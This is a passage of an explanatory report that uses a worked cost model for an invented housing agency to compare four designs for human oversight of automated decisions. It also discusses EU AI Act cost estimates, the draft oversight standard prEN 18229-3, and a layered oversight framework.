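| Review of contested decisions | 18 | 16 | 6 hours 45 minutes | €38.03 |
| Approval of the riskiest 1,000 | 8 | 60 | 50 minutes | €28.30 |

Referring only the riskiest cases to reviewers makes by far the best use of their time, but requiring human approval for every case has the lowest total cost. The 9,000 cases outside the risky group still contain 80 errors, and each error costs €2,000, so looking for them saves more than it costs.

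### Which assumptions change the ranking?

The choice depends mostly on how much harm an uncorrected error does. Requiring approval for every case stops 40 more errors a day than requiring it only for the riskiest cases, and costs €27,000 more in reviewers' time and waiting, or €675 for each extra error stopped. If an uncorrected error does less than €675 of harm, as might be true of a refused store card, the agency should require approval only for the riskiest cases.

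Better software can also make full approval a poor choice. If only 20 decisions a day were wrong and the risk ranking worked as well as before, full approval would cost €5.00 per decision, compared with €3.10 for referring the riskiest cases and €4.00 for no oversight. The reviewers would cost the same but have a tenth as many errors to find.

Referral depends on how well the system ranks cases by risk. If the ranking were no better than chance, the 1,000 referred cases would contain 20 errors, and reviewers would stop ten of them. The cost would rise to €38.30 per decision, slightly more than for post-hoc review. Reviewing a random sample of the cases that were not referred would show whether the ranking works.

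Reviewers who see fewer cases can spend longer on each. At 12 minutes a case, the agency would need 33 reviewers for the riskiest 1,000 cases. If the extra time raised their catch rate to 80%, they would stop 96 errors, almost as many as the 83 reviewers who check every case, and the cost would fall to €21.70 per decision. But quadrupling the time may not raise the catch rate that much, because a reviewer who lacks the relevant payroll record will not find the error in 12 minutes either.

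Post-hoc review does badly in the table mainly because nine in ten wronged people never object. If half of them objected, 25 reviewers would correct 80 errors and the cost would fall to €28.59, almost the same as referral. A clear letter and a short form could therefore help more than faster reviewers.

Mistaken overrides could reverse the ranking most easily. If reviewers overturn 10% of the correct outputs they see, full approval produces 980 mistaken overrides a day and referral produces 88. Full approval then loses its advantage over referral if each mistaken override costs more than about €59. Paying housing support to someone who is not entitled to it could easily cost more than that. The basic model leaves out these mistakes, so it overstates the advantage of whichever design reviews the most cases.

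### When one fault hits many people

The table assumes errors arrive at a steady rate, but live monitoring is for sudden faults, such as a corrupted data feed. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a fault makes 30% of them wrong. The system will have issued 75 wrong decisions if someone stops it after 15 minutes, and 600 if they stop it after two hours.

At €2,000 each, the 525 extra errors would cause €1.05 million of harm. Paying someone to monitor the system for ten hours a day costs €400 a day. If that person reliably cuts the delay from two hours to 15 minutes, the monitoring pays for itself if such a fault occurs at least once every seven years or so.

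Whether 15 minutes is realistic depends on how visible the fault is. If the agency normally refuses 20% of claims, it will refuse about 50 of the 250 it decides in 15 minutes, and that number will typically vary by about six by chance. A fault that adds 75 wrongful refusals would clearly stand out, and an automatic alert could detect it within a few minutes. But one that makes 1% of decisions wrong adds only two or three refusals, too few to distinguish from normal variation, so audits are better at finding such faults.

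The 15 minutes also have to include time to understand the problem, decide to stop the system and stop it. The agency then has to find the 75 people and reopen their cases, because stopping the system doesn't correct what it has already done.

### What did officials expect oversight to cost?

The official estimates date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A cost table published with the Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts businesses' direct costs of meeting the substantive requirements at €6,000–7,000 per application initially and €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs. Verifying compliance would add €3,000–7,500. The proposal's explanatory memorandum describes the €5,000–8,000 as the yearly cost of the time users, now called deployers, spend on human oversight.

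At €40 an hour, that buys between 125 and 200 hours a year, or 30 to 48 minutes per working day. This might be enough for someone to check alerts and read a weekly report. In the invented agency, approving every decision takes 500 hours and €20,000 a day, so even the higher estimate would cover only 40% of one day's approvals. The estimate is an average across many kinds of system. It may be reasonable for a tool that handles a few cases a week, but it can't be used to predict the cost of pre-validation at high volume.

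According to DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) estimated total compliance costs of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. This larger figure, which often appears in debates about the Act, covers training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness as well as human oversight.

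Critics of the proposal applied the 17% to all spending on AI and estimated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers worked on the study, replied that this was wrong because the main costs fall only on high-risk systems. The critics had also used an upper-bound estimate, which made no allowance for what companies would do anyway.

The study is also limited because it calculated only compliance costs, as the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out. In the model's terms, it estimated part of *rc* and left out the errors that oversight prevents and the time that applicants spend waiting. A deployer cannot choose a design from that figure alone, because the design with the lowest compliance costs may also catch the fewest errors.

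### The draft European standard

A draft technical standard, prEN 18229-3, would give providers a more structured way to choose an oversight design. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and DIN, the German standards institute, describes it as not specific to any sector. The contents list is free to read in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the full draft costs at least €105.20.

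Under the headings, a provider would first identify risk scenarios, then consider the "reaction timeframe", and then select and document its oversight measures. That order makes sense because a measure that takes two minutes to work cannot prevent harm that occurs within two seconds. Two other headings cover "overload and conflict" and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The list does not specify what a provider must do in either case, or how short the timeframe must be for intervention to count as infeasible.

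The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

| Category in the draft | Closest design |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Post-hoc review |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Live monitoring with deactivation, where an alarm calls the overseer |
| Continuous monitoring | Live monitoring with deactivation, where the overseer watches throughout |

Approval beforehand falls outside the three general categories and appears to be covered in a separate part on remote biometric identification, which has headings on technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs" and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. This matches Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires prior approval only for biometric matches. Built-in limits also have no category of their own, though a provider might use them where people cannot feasibly intervene.

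Other headings address gaps in the wording of Article 14. One is "Testing for automation bias", whereas the Act only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Another limits residual risk where the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. Depending on the detail, this could stop a provider from selling a system with a serious known weakness and relying on a line in the manual to warn caseworkers about it. Separate requirements cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state.

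The public enquiry, in which national members and others can comment, closed in Germany on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The standards bodies do not appear to have announced the result by early December.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that key AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if their enquiry was positive. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, confirms that such a draft could go straight to publication. Comments made during the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so if a union or patients' group found a weakness in the draft this September, providers might still follow the uncorrected text.

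Providers can rely on the legal presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. The first standard to be cited, on quality management, was about to enter its enquiry in late October 2025, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es (*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). If the oversight standard also took about a year from the start of its enquiry in August 2026, it would be cited roughly four months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

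On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also criticised the process and called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Providers that sell outside Europe may eventually also be able to consult ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists it among the standards in development.

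### Who does which part?

The draft standard sorts measures by when a person acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that 20 researchers published in March 2026 after a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, adds the question of who acts. It separates the task, such as diagnosing a patient with an AI tool, from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
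- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how people use the system.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering a hospital's model to be retrained after patients report problems.

People in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass a problem to another layer. The radiologist can correct one report but cannot retrain the model, so someone else has to know about the error to stop it from recurring.

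The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Bad audio makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and may lower their scores.

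A hiring manager gets a warning when the audio or transcript is poor and can ignore the score. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. Either can stop the system. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two of the overseers would each leave a problem to the other, so the researchers called for clearer roles.

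This is useful evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether overseers who use it catch more errors. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, and that these systems may need guardrails set before deployment.

### The four designs side by side

| Design | Speed | Accountability | Practicality | Best use |
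|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-validation | Delays every decision, but stops a caught error before it does harm | Names the person who approved, who may take the blame for a system they could not check | Staff needs grow with volume, and hurried reviewers approve almost everything | Severe or irreversible harm, where the decision can wait |
| Post-hoc review | No delay for correct outputs, but errors last until someone corrects them | The deployer must answer the objection, with reasons on record | Needs fewer staff, but relies on people to notice errors and object | Reversible decisions that people know about and can answer with facts the system lacked |
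| Live monitoring with deactivation | Can stop a fault within minutes, seldom within seconds | Depends on records of what the overseer saw and could do | One person can cover many outputs, but attention fades and the system needs a safe state | Visible faults that affect many people and build up over minutes or hours |
| Design-time constraints | Can act within milliseconds | Often spread among the people who set, approved and changed the limits | Cheap to run, but someone must foresee the danger and keep the limits up to date | Dangers that software can measure, and harm too fast for a person to stop |

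### A combination for the housing agency

Suppose the housing agency in the invented example, which makes 10,000 decisions a day, combines all four designs. A built-in rule bars the system from refusing a claim on its own if payroll records conflict with the declared income or the tenant has reported an eviction date. The eviction rule applies even when the system is confident, because an error there would do unusually severe harm. These cases and other doubtful claims make up the 1,000 that go for approval to eight caseworkers, who stop 60 errors.

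The other 140 errors take effect. Each refusal letter lists the employers and incomes the system used and comes with a one-page objection form. If this raises the share of wronged people who object from 10% to 30%, 42 of them will do so, along with the same 196 others as before. Twenty reviewers then correct 34 more errors.

If the refusal rate jumps, an alert goes to a duty officer, who can halt the system in a safe state without asking a manager. Every month, auditors spend 12 minutes on each of 750 randomly chosen decisions and report the causes of any errors to the person responsible for the built-in rules.

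The combination takes about 31 people, including cover for the duty officer's ten-hour day, and stops or corrects 94 errors a day. Full approval takes 83 people and stops 100. In the basic model, the combination costs €23.81 per decision, slightly more than the €23.00 for full approval, because some of its corrections come late. But if reviewers wrongly overturn 10% of the correct outputs they see, the combination produces about 870 fewer mistaken overrides a day, which makes it cheaper once each mistake costs more than about €9. It also includes a way to stop a sudden fault, which the figure for full approval does not cover.

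The agency should replace the invented numbers with its own as soon as it can. It could measure the caseworkers' catch rate by planting errors, and use the audit to find how many errors remain in uncontested cases. If the audit traced 30 errors a day to the software that confuses people with the same name, fixing that software would prevent half as many errors as the eight caseworkers stop, without adding any reviews.

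The combination gives two chances to catch the mistake in the case of the tenant with the mixed-up payroll record. The claim goes to a caseworker because the records conflict. If the caseworker misses the mistake, the tenant can still spot it, because the refusal letter names an employer they have never worked for.
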